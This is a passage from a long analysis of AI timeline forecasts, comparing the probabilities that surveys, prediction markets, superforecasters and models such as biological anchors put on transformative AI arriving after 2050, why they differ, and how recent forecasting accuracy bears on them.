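| AGI is impossible | Modelled, with 10% weight at the start | No separate allowance | No separate allowance |

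### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argues mainly from the abilities that AI still lacks. He also reasons from economic trends, and he doesn't use a formal model. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

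The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* sets out Erdil's earlier reasons for caution. AI had improved much faster at specialised skills such as mathematics and programming than at acting independently over long periods, using common sense or handling everyday physical tasks. This fits a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, in which tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines. One explanation is that evolution has refined perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have done mathematics for only a few thousand, so the abilities we take for granted may be more complicated. If so, rapid progress in programming is weak evidence of how soon AI can do everything else.

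This is a serious objection to the AI Futures Project's approach, which starts from programming. The usual reply is that AI doesn't need every human ability to automate AI research, and that automated researchers could then develop the missing abilities. Erdil evidently gives this reply some weight, since the 20% would otherwise be lower. Part of the original argument may also weaken soon, because Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

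Erdil has also argued that revenue, especially that of the chipmaker Nvidia, is a better trend to extrapolate than test scores, because nobody knows how impressive a system has to look before it can do most remote jobs. When Kokotajlo extrapolated AI revenue until it made up most of the world economy, he got a date in the early 2030s, so to get a median of 2040, you have to expect revenue growth to slow well before then.

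Erdil's dates have changed a lot. In 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that automating everything people can do remotely was about 30 years off, or about 2055. Besiroglu, also a guest, would have put it about five years earlier. Around the same time, Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was between 2055 and 2060. In both forecasts, Erdil put more than half the probability after 2050.

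A median of 2040 puts at most half the probability after 2050. We can estimate it more closely by using the 20% chance of an intelligence explosion as a second point and fitting a lognormal curve through both. The curve would leave about 40% after 2050 if full automation came at the same time as the explosion, and about 34% if automation came two years later. Erdil didn't give either figure, and his probability for transformative AI arriving after 2050 is presumably lower, because full automation is harder to reach.

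## Why do the sources differ so widely?

Forecasts put anywhere from 6% to at least 96% probability on transformative AI arriving after 2050. Much of this spread comes from differences in what people are forecasting and when they made the forecast, either of which can move the figure by more than 30 percentage points. Changing the forecasters or the model inputs can move it by about 25 points.

In the table below, "published" means the source gives a probability for 2050. "Derived" means the figure follows from published numbers by arithmetic, often only as an upper or lower bound. "Interpolated" means the figure depends on a line or curve drawn through the published points or extended past them. The table omits a few thinly traded Manifold markets.

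| Who or what produced it | Event | Date | After 2050 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AGI | December 2025 | 6% | Published |
| Third AI Futures forecaster | Automated coder | Mid-2026 | 6–9% | Interpolated |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Second half of 2026 | About 9% | Interpolated |
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI's inputs | Transformative AI | Late 2023 or after | 15% | Published |
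| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | December 2025 | About 22% | Interpolated |
| Biological anchors, faster algorithms | Transformative AI affordable | December 2026 | About 30% | Derived |
| Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | 34–40% | Interpolated |
| Samotsvety | AGI | January 2023 | 37% | Published |
| Metaculus | Transformative AI | October 2025 | 38–42% | Interpolated |
| Cotra's own view | Transformative AI | August 2022 | 40% | Published |
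| Manifold | First general AI system | April 2026 | At most 41% | Derived |
| Müller and Bostrom's experts | Most professions | 2012–13 | 39–50% | Interpolated |
| Tournament experts | Four tests of "advanced AI" | October 2022 | 41–46% | Interpolated |
| AI researchers | Every task (HLMI) | October 2023 | About 47% | Interpolated |
| Sentinel, five forecasters | Superintelligence | Spring 2026 | At most about 50% each | Derived |
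| AI researchers | HLMI, reworded | 2019 | Over 50% | Derived |
| Metaculus | Ten-year average growth above 6% | June 2025 | About 53% | Interpolated |
| Biological anchors, Cotra's inputs | Transformative AI affordable | 2020 | 54% | Published |
| Tournament experts | Bostrom affirms AGI | October 2022 | 54.5% | Published |
| Expert panel's superforecasters | AGI | Spring 2026 | About 56% | Interpolated |
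| Metaculus | World output doubles in four years | October 2025 | 57% | Published |
| Expert panel's experts | AGI | Spring 2026 | 60% | Derived |
| Metaculus | World output 30% above any earlier year | February 2026 | About 60% | Interpolated |
| AI researchers | Every task (HLMI) | 2016 and 2022 | About 60% | Interpolated |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs | Transformative AI | 2022–23 | 62% | Published |
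| Tournament superforecasters | Four tests of "advanced AI" | October 2022 | About 68% | Interpolated |
| Tournament superforecasters | Bostrom affirms AGI | October 2022 | 79.5% | Published |
| Biological anchors, superforecasters' inputs | Transformative AI affordable | October 2022 | About 80% | Published |
| AI researchers | Every job (FAOL) | October 2023 | About 81% | Interpolated |
| Tournament experts, follow-up survey | Growth above 15% | Winter 2022–23 | At least 84% | Derived |
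| Tournament superforecasters, follow-up survey | AGI | Winter 2022–23 | At least 87% | Derived |
| Davidson's model | AGI | 2021 | About 89% | Published |
| AI researchers | Every job (FAOL) | 2022 | 90% | Published |
| Expert panel's experts | Growth above 15% | 2025–26 | Probably over 90% | Derived |
| Tournament superforecasters, follow-up survey | Growth above 15% | Winter 2022–23 | At least 96% | Derived |

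All the figures below 25% date from late 2023 or later and concern what AI will be able to do. Apart from Davidson's model, which leaves out nearly all evidence about AI, every figure above 80% concerns economic growth or the replacement of all human labour.

To find out how much each factor matters, we need pairs of forecasts that differ only in that factor. Few such pairs exist, so the last column of the next table lists each pair's other differences.

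| Factor | Comparison | Change after 2050 | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Every task and every job, 2023 | 34 points | Earlier questions, disruption clause |
| Event | Metaculus in October 2025, general AI and 30% growth | About 35 points | Some of the forecasters |
| Date | Metaculus general AI, early 2022 and late 2026 | At least 40 points | Some of the forecasters |
| Date | Every task, 2022 and 2023 | 13 points | Wider pool of researchers |
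| People | Superforecasters and experts on AGI, 2022 | 25 points | Very little |
| People | Superforecasters and experts on AGI, 2026 | 4 points, reversed | Very little |
| Model inputs | Biological anchors, Cotra and superforecasters | 26 points | Nothing |
| Question format | Every task, asked by year or by probability | 22 points | Nothing |

### What people are forecasting

The AI Impacts surveys offer the best evidence that forecasts depend on which question people are asked, because software assigned the questions at random. In 2023, respondents asked about automating every job (FAOL) put 34 percentage points more probability after 2050 than those asked about automating every task (HLMI). The gap was 30 points in 2022 and about 25 in 2016. Most of it probably comes from how people understood the questions rather than from one event being harder than the other.

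The events in the 2022 tournament differ in difficulty. The superforecasters' figure rises from about 68% for the four tests to 79.5% for Bostrom's recognition of AGI. In the follow-up survey, it is higher still, at least 87% for AI that can replace all human labour and at least 96% for growth above 15%. Part of that further rise may be due to the extra respondents, since many more people answered the follow-up survey than the tournament's AI questions.

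In the follow-up survey, the 78 superforecasters who answered both questions gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and economic growth above 15% a 3.8% chance. Many people call both events "transformative AI", but these forecasters thought the growth was less than a third as likely as AGI. The difference is only 9 points because a stricter definition can't lower a forecast by many points when it is already close to 0%.

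In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave about a 20% chance that the first general AI system would come after 2050, compared with about 40% for transformative AI and about 55% for a year of 30% economic growth. Partly different groups of people answered each question, but doubt about whether AI would cause such growth can still explain most of the gap between the 20% and 55% figures.

At that time, the general-AI forecast implied a 55% chance of arrival by the end of 2035 and a further 25% between 2036 and 2050. Forecasters on a separate question gave a 58% chance that 30% growth would follow human-level AI within 15 years. AI that arrives by 2035 has the full 15 years before the end of 2050. AI that arrives later has about half of that on average, so its chance is roughly halved:

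0.55 × 58% + 0.25 × 29% ≈ 39%

That leaves 61% after 2050, close to the 55% from the direct question. The calculation generously treats the first general AI system as human-level AI, but it suggests the two crowds have broadly compatible views.

Other answers on Metaculus fit less well. In its collection of questions about the world five years after AGI, 35 forecasters gave a median of 7.4% for average annual growth in world output, with quartiles of 3.4% and 11.6%. At the median rate, output would double in about ten years, and the forecast puts less than a 25% chance on growth above 15%. The forecasters who expect 25% growth only about four years after AGI must be a different group or have had something else in mind when they answered.

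### How long after the ability comes the economic effect?

One of the main disagreements behind the table is whether AI is likely to be able to do most work for decades before the economy changes much. METR (2025) notes that some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt that its effects would be so dramatic. To study this disagreement, METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how AI would affect society in several hypothetical situations.

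Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will be adopted slowly. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check, such as proofs, and on open-ended ones. A company can't check a new strategy or a redesigned hospital the way a mathematician checks a proof, so it has good reason to move slowly even when the AI is capable.

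Sarma and colleagues list several more reasons for delay. Regulators have to approve new products, insurers and courts have to settle who is liable when something goes wrong, and workers may resist. Factories and robots take time to build. Firms may also have to spend years retraining staff and reorganising before a new technology improves their output. Economists call this the "productivity J-curve", because measured productivity can stay flat or dip before it rises.

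The speed of adoption can determine whether AI meets a growth-based definition of transformative. Suppose AI can do 80% of the world's work at almost no cost, but people still have to do the other 20%. If everyone moves to the remaining work, output can rise at most fivefold. A fivefold rise over ten years means growth of 17.5% a year, which passes the 15% threshold for transformative AI. Over thirty years, it means only 5.5% a year. The world ends up just as rich in both cases, but a forecaster who expects slow adoption would answer "never" when asked when growth will exceed 15%.

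The case for explosive growth starts from the remaining 20%. If AI can do that work too, the number of people no longer limits production. Today, building more factories brings smaller and smaller gains unless there are more workers to run them. Companies can't manufacture human workers, but they can build more computers and run more copies of an AI worker. If a group of AI workers earned enough in two years to pay for another group just as large, their number would double every two years, and anything they produced by themselves would grow by about 41% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth based on roughly this reasoning.

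Those who expect rapid adoption also think that very capable AI would remove many of the obstacles to using it. Sarma and colleagues describe this view: such systems could learn on the job, fit into existing organisations and work out how to deploy themselves, while companies and countries would adopt them for fear of falling behind. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, far faster than factories adopted electricity.

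That figure measures how quickly people will try a free website, which isn't the same as rebuilding a company around it. The usual evidence for slow effects is also weak. A Danish study found hardly any effect on jobs or wages, but it ended in early 2024. In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI's help, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Neither result is much evidence about AI that can do a whole job unaided, and both sides would expect slow growth before such AI exists.

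AI researchers expect a delay of uncertain length between the arrival of HLMI and an explosive increase in the pace of technological progress. About 300 of the respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues estimated the chance of such an increase. Their median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

If we combine this delay with the forecast for HLMI and draw straight lines between the published points, we get the following chances of explosive progress by the end of 2050.

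| HLMI arrives | Chance | Chance that explosive progress follows by 2050 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 10% | 67% | 6.7% |
| 2028–2031 | 10% | 61% | 6.1% |
| 2032–2047 | 30% | 39% | 11.8% |
| 2048–2050 | 3% | 14% | 0.4% |
| **Total by 2050** | **53%** | | **25%** |

That leaves about 75% after 2050, compared with 47% for HLMI. The 28-point difference is rough because it combines an average forecast for HLMI with median answers about the delay, and because some kinds of AI could speed up technology before machines can do every task. But the 75% figure is probably the closest these surveys come to a forecast of transformative AI, and it is much nearer to the figure for every job than to the more widely quoted figure for every task.

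The expert panel's growth forecasts imply a probability of over 90% that economic growth above 15% will come after 2050. The panel's experts give AGI about a 22% chance by 2040, so if explosive growth always followed ten years later, it would have a 22% chance by 2050, leaving 78% for later. To reach over 90%, the experts must also doubt that AGI would ever make the economy grow that fast, or expect a much longer delay.

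Slow adoption delays only the forecasts that require the growth to happen, such as those on Metaculus, and not forecasts that use Cotra's definition.

### When they made the forecast

In early 2022, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was about 2055, which put more than half the probability after 2050. In late 2026 the share is about 9%. Much of the change came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. According to Hadshar, the median had already reached 2040 by the end of October.

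A rise during 2025 interrupted the fall. The number of forecasters has also grown, from about 1,500 in Metaculus' early 2025 copy of the question to about 1,900, and the newer forecasters may have different opinions from the earlier ones.

Surveys of AI researchers show a smaller fall between 2022 and 2023, of about 13 points for AI that can do every task and 9 points for AI that can do every job. The reason is unclear. Grace and colleagues also repeated questions about 32 narrower tasks, such as translating speech or writing a song. On average, the date for an even chance of AI doing these tasks moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of them it moved later, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. So researchers didn't, on the whole, come to expect particular abilities much sooner. They may have changed their minds about how far those abilities were from doing everything, or their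 long-range answers may be less stable.

The probability that Samotsvety's forecasters put on transformative AI arriving after 2050 fell further, by about 25 percentage points over the winter of 2022–23, even though nearly the same people answered both times. By the second forecast they had also spent more time on the arguments, so not all of the change is due to news about AI.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. This makes it hard to compare an old forecast from one group with a new one from another. A survey from 2022 may look more sceptical than a newer forecast only because it is older.

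In autumn 2026, people used AI to prove several mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Nearly all the sources also predate these proofs, including the tournament, every survey of AI researchers in the table, the 2026 expert panel and the forecasts from the AI Futures Project. The researchers surveyed in 2023 did not expect AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics on its own until 2050.

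Only two forecasts came after these results. On 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The Metaculus general-AI question had a median of April 2030 at some point after 10 November, seven months earlier than the median in the table, which predates the results. That is a small change, but the question also requires a robot to build a model car, and better mathematics doesn't help much with that. It is hard to guess how much the results would change researchers' forecasts in a new survey, because their forecasts for particular tasks and for all tasks moved so differently in 2023.

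### Who made the forecast

On the tournament's AGI question, superforecasters put 25 percentage points more probability on arrival after 2050 than experts did. The gap was about the same on the four tests of advanced AI. Both groups answered the same questions at the same time, after months of discussion, so the gap is a good measure of how much forecasts in 2022 depended on who was asked.

By 2026 the gap between superforecasters and experts had nearly closed. On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, superforecasters gave about a 56% probability that AGI would arrive after 2050, and experts gave 60%. That was 23 points lower than in 2022 for superforecasters and 5 points higher for experts. The experts in the two years had different backgrounds and the definition of AGI changed, so the increase doesn't show that experts became more sceptical. The superforecasters also weren't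 necessarily the same people as in 2022.

A question that some panelists answered twice is more informative. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters took both the first and eighth surveys, nine months apart. Each time, they forecast AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The difference between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, even though the same people answered both times.

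Superforecasters now expect at least one nearer milestone sooner than experts do. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the general public. Four months of argument between superforecasters and experts in 2022 hardly changed either group's views, so AI's progress over the next few years seems to have persuaded the superforecasters more than the experts' arguments did.

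Superforecasters also disagreed with other skilled amateurs in 2022, so people with forecasting experience evidently don't share one view. Hadshar reports that in October of that year, the Metaculus median for a general AI system was 2040, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 2060 for advanced AI. The superforecasters' question included only some of the Metaculus criteria, which made it an easier target, yet their date was 20 years later.

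Forecasts can differ more within a group than between groups. About one in seven of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave answers that leave at most a 25% probability for HLMI after 2050, and a similar number gave answers that leave at least 90%. These researchers have similar training, yet their answers differ by at least 65 points, more than twice the gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022. A group's average therefore depends heavily on which members take part.

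### What goes into the model

The effect of a model's inputs is easier to isolate than the effect of opinions, because an analyst can change some inputs and leave the rest of the model alone. Replacing Cotra's forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithms with the superforecasters' raises the biological anchors model's probability of arrival after 2050 from 54% to about 80%. Similar changes to the 2023 version of the Direct Approach raise its probability from 30% to 62%. Both increases are mostly due to the superforecasters expecting spending on training runs to grow much more slowly.

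These inputs matter only if training a transformative model takes far more computation than anyone can afford today. Hadshar points out that if the requirement is low enough, even the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with very early arrival. The two models also assume different requirements, which explains most of the 18-point difference between them when both use the superforecasters' inputs.

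### What forecasts leave out and what analysts add

Some forecasts, including those for HLMI and those from the AI Futures Project, leave out disruptions or deliberate slowdowns. This omission matters most for forecasts that put little probability after 2050. A 10% chance of a slowdown lasting past 2050 would add about 9 points to the AI Futures Project's 6%, at most about 5 points to the 47% for HLMI, and only 2 points to a forecast that already puts 80% after 2050. Leaving out disruptions therefore widens the differences between the sources.

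Whether a source explicitly allows for "never" seems to explain little of the spread. Few sources separate "never" from arrival after 2100, but the combined probability of the two varies surprisingly little from source to source.

| | 2051–2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI's inputs | 6% | 9% |
| Samotsvety, AGI | 18% | 19% |
| AI researchers in 2023, every task | About 24% | About 23% |
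| Metaculus in July 2025, transformative AI | About 24% | 11% |
| Biological anchors, Cotra's inputs | 32% | 22% |
| Tournament experts, AGI | 39.5% | 15% |
| Expert panel in 2026, AGI | 40% | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, AGI | 54% | 25% |

Across most forecasts, the probability of transformative AI arriving after 2100 or never varies by 16 points, while the probability of it arriving in 2051–2100 varies by 48. The sources therefore disagree mostly about the second half of this century, not about whether transformative AI will ever arrive. The main exceptions are Davidson's model, which puts 80% on after 2100 or never, and the forecasts for AI doing every job and for explosive growth.

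The figures also depend on how analysts turn a few answers into a full curve. For a typical respondent to the HLMI question, a gamma curve puts 5 percentage points less probability after 2050 than a straight line does. Using another reasonable curve would change most of the interpolated figures in the main table by no more than that. The method of combining people's answers can matter more. On the question about every job, the median answers about fixed years put 96% of the probability after 2050, while the mean answers put 85% there.

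The format of the question has a larger effect than either. Asking researchers for probabilities instead of years raised the probability they put on HLMI arriving after 2050 by about 22 percentage points. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the difference can't be due to the people, the date or the event. This difference is almost as large as the gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022. Most other sources used only one format. The expert panel, for example, asked for the year of AGI's arrival, the format that produced earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

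### Which causes can't be separated

The factors' effects don't add up to the total spread, because they overlap and each depends on where a forecast starts. In the follow-up survey to the tournament, for example, experts' probability was about twice that of superforecasters for AGI by 2070, but about four times as high for growth above 15%. So neither the choice of forecasters nor the choice of event has a single, fixed effect.

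Anyone can join or leave Metaculus, so it is hard to tell whether its forecast changed because time passed or because different people were forecasting. The superforecasters' probability fell from 79.5% in 2022 to about 56% in 2026, but the definition also changed between those two forecasts. Samotsvety's 25-point fall shows that the same people can change their minds by that much, but it doesn't show that these superforecasters changed theirs.

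The widest unexplained gap is between two forecasts of "AGI" from 2026. In the spring, the expert panel put a 60% probability on AGI arriving after 2050, while the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system implied about 14%. The forecasts were made at almost the same time, so the difference must come from the event being forecast, the forecasters and how the organisers asked them.

A good part of the difference probably comes from how the sources define the event. The panel's AGI must beat strong professionals in every desk job and be on sale at a reasonable price, while the Metaculus system has to pass four tests. Metaculus forecasts put about 20 percentage points more probability on transformative AI arriving after 2050 than on a system first passing those tests after 2050. If the panel's definition adds about as much, differences in the forecasters and the question format would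 account for the remaining 26 points or so. That would be similar to the gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022. This split is untested, because nobody has asked both groups the same question.

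## Does recent accuracy show which forecasts to trust?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but many of the people who made such forecasts also made predictions about AI that can now be checked. Most of them expected slower progress than there was, and superforecasters were usually further off than AI experts. This is a good reason to think the 2022 forecasts that predicted a late arrival were too late. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between a 15% and a 60% probability of arrival after 2050, because people on both sides often made similar predictions about the past few years and were surprised by the same events.

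### The 2022 tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result on each of four AI tests. The tests include MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, an exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

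| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

The experts did better on all four, though they too thought the Olympiad result very unlikely. Superforecasters did better on climate technology, which helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of at least 30, and the experts were further off. Experts seem to have expected more progress in their own fields than superforecasters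 did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Each group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The questions favored these rules because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

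Forecasters had also underestimated AI before the tournament. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best MATH score in June 2022 would be 12.7%. Many of them considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best model scored about 50%. Forecasters' predictions were too low again in a second contest for 2023, but Steinhardt's own were about right, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th.

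Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus crowd was also well calibrated in these contests, and that the forecasts from superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, were too low by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters hadn't. However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts did worse than forecasters, so it is clearer which way the forecasts erred than which group was most accurate.

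The superforecasters may deserve their reputation despite their poor results on AI. Most earned the title by predicting geopolitical events, and Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that their skill at this lasts for years. Expecting little change is often right in geopolitics but may be a mistake when forecasting AI benchmarks.

### Forecasts made since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had the same trouble. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The advance was smaller than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 solved five problems out of 15, and a reader pointed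 out that earlier models had already solved three between them. Still, AI had reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 almost five years early. A quarter of the panel's superforecasters had expected faster progress, predicting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of programming task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

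In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compares forecasts from several groups with about 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

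| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
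| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and so isn't a neutral judge. But the failures include two of Todd's own five formal forecasts, which were much too slow; the other three fell within the stated range. Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders is more doubtful. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, counts four misses among five settled predictions, several of them by company leaders, though the site deliberately collects the loudest claims.

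The mathematical result is the most striking because it surprised people with very different expectations about AGI. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. As late as summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

### Did people who expected AI soon do better?

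If short-range accuracy showed who was right about AGI, people who expected it early should have predicted 2025 better than people who expected it late. A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, partly tests this. The site collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, whom it recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030.

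| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

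These forecasts are much more accurate than the others in this section, at least on benchmarks, and one of them was too high, so the survey's participants were not making the same mistake as the superforecasters of 2022. But Epoch AI found that participants who expected HLMI after 2030 were only slightly more accurate than those who expected it by 2030, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

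This result mainly compares people who expected HLMI in the 2020s with those who expected it in the 2030s. Ninety percent of the participants expected it by 2040, so no more than about 42 expected it later, and even fewer could have expected it after 2050. The result therefore doesn't show whether someone who puts 80% probability on HLMI arriving after 2050 would have done as well.

The AI Futures Project's record shows that forecasters can also overestimate progress, and that the verdict on an early forecast can change within a year. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised that figure to about 75%. The score on SWE-Bench Verified had reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, while revenue had grown slightly faster than they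 predicted. By November, the group thought that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) based that conclusion on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times.

### Why the misses count against late forecasts

Alexander notes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts deny that AI is a special case. If this were only bad luck, forecasters should have overestimated progress about as often, so the repeated underestimates suggest that they aren't learning enough from their errors. Todd's explanation fits this pattern. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new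 one, but the new trend continued.

Recent progress is also evidence about the longer run. Many people who expect a long wait think progress will slow down before AI can transform the economy. Each year without a slowdown rules out one of the times when it could have happened. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly treats a year of programming progress on or above the trend as evidence that fast progress will last longer.

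The effect on a late forecast could be large. Suppose AI has been moving twice as fast as the tournament's superforecasters expected in 2022, and will go on doing so. The 28 years to the end of 2050 would then bring what they expected to take 56 years, until 2078. Drawing a straight line between their answers about AGI for 2050 and 2100 gives:

F(2078) ≈ 20.5% + 54.3% × 28/50 ≈ 51%

If that is the new probability by 2050, the probability after 2050 falls from 79.5% to 49%. Correcting an early forecast in the opposite direction changes the probability after 2050 very little. If progress runs at three-quarters of the pace Kokotajlo expected in December 2025, the 25 years to 2050 will bring the progress he expected in about 19 years. He gave AGI a 94% chance of arriving by 2050, with most of that probability on much earlier years, so the probability after 2050 would still be small.

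The factor of two is invented, and the calculation assumes that a surprise on benchmarks means an equal surprise in progress towards AGI. It also needs care when applied to newer forecasts. By 2026, superforecasters had seen the Olympiad result and much other evidence, so their answers that year, which implied a probability of only about 56% for arrival after 2050, already include part of the correction. Their forecasts for programming tasks that spring suggest they may still not have corrected enough.

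### How far a result moves the odds

To see what a resolved question says about 2050, imagine two views. The early view puts 15% after 2050 and the late view puts 80%. Someone who thinks them equally likely to be right should put 47.5% after 2050, the average of the two. When a result comes in, Bayes' rule says how to change the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(result if early view is right) / P(result if late view is right)

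Say AI reaches a certain benchmark score by the end of the year, and the early view had given this a 90% chance and the late view 80%. The odds move from 1:1 to 90:80, so the early view's probability rises from 50% to 53%. The probability after 2050 falls by only two points:

0.53 × 15% + 0.47 × 80% ≈ 46%

| Result | Chance on early view | Chance on late view | Early view afterwards | After 2050 |
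|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% | 47.5% |
| Both expected it | 90% | 80% | 53% | 46% |
| Neither expected it | 5% | 4% | 56% | 44% |
| Only the early view thought it likely | 60% | 15% | 80% | 28% |

How much a result favours one view over another depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so even an astonishing result may not favour either by much. The Millennium Prize problem may be an example, since people who expected AGI soon had also considered a solution unlikely. A better response is to suspect that both views are missing something, and to take seriously a third view in which AI improves faster than either predicted.

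The tournament's benchmark results did favour the experts over the other group. Multiplying the four ratios in the first table gives about 65, so if the questions were independent, the odds would shift by about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. They weren't independent, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved, and two were about mathematics. If the questions amounted to a single test, the shift would be closer to 3 to 1.

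Choosing between the groups can't change the long-range figure much. On the question about Bostrom and AGI, superforecasters put a 79.5% probability on after 2050, and AI experts put 54%. Weighting the groups equally gives 67%, weighting them 3 to 1 in favor of the experts gives 60%, and weighting them 65 to 1 gives just over 54%. A probability below 54% requires concluding that the experts' own forecast was too late.

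Even this assumes that people who are better at predicting benchmarks are also better at predicting AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with views about the danger of human extinction, and the correlations were all close to zero. That is somewhat discouraging, but the test covered opinions about risk, and accurate forecasters might still agree about dates.

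### Benchmarks and the economy

Two people can make the same forecasts for 2028 but very different ones for 2050. One may think that an AI that passes every programming test will soon be able to do most jobs, while the other thinks the tests leave out most of what makes workers useful. Lifland and Erdil disagreed for this reason, according to Epoch AI. If both forecasters expected a high score on the tests, seeing one doesn't show whose 2050 forecast to trust.

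The same scores could even be a reason to trust benchmarks less. If AI passes a test years earlier than forecast and little else changes, the test may have been easier than people thought, or may have measured something less important. Todd used to suspect this of FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, and expected a larger gap between solving them and having new mathematical ideas. AI then solved hundreds of open problems, so the high scores in mathematics did reflect a deeper ability. This may not hold for open-ended work, where answers are harder to check.

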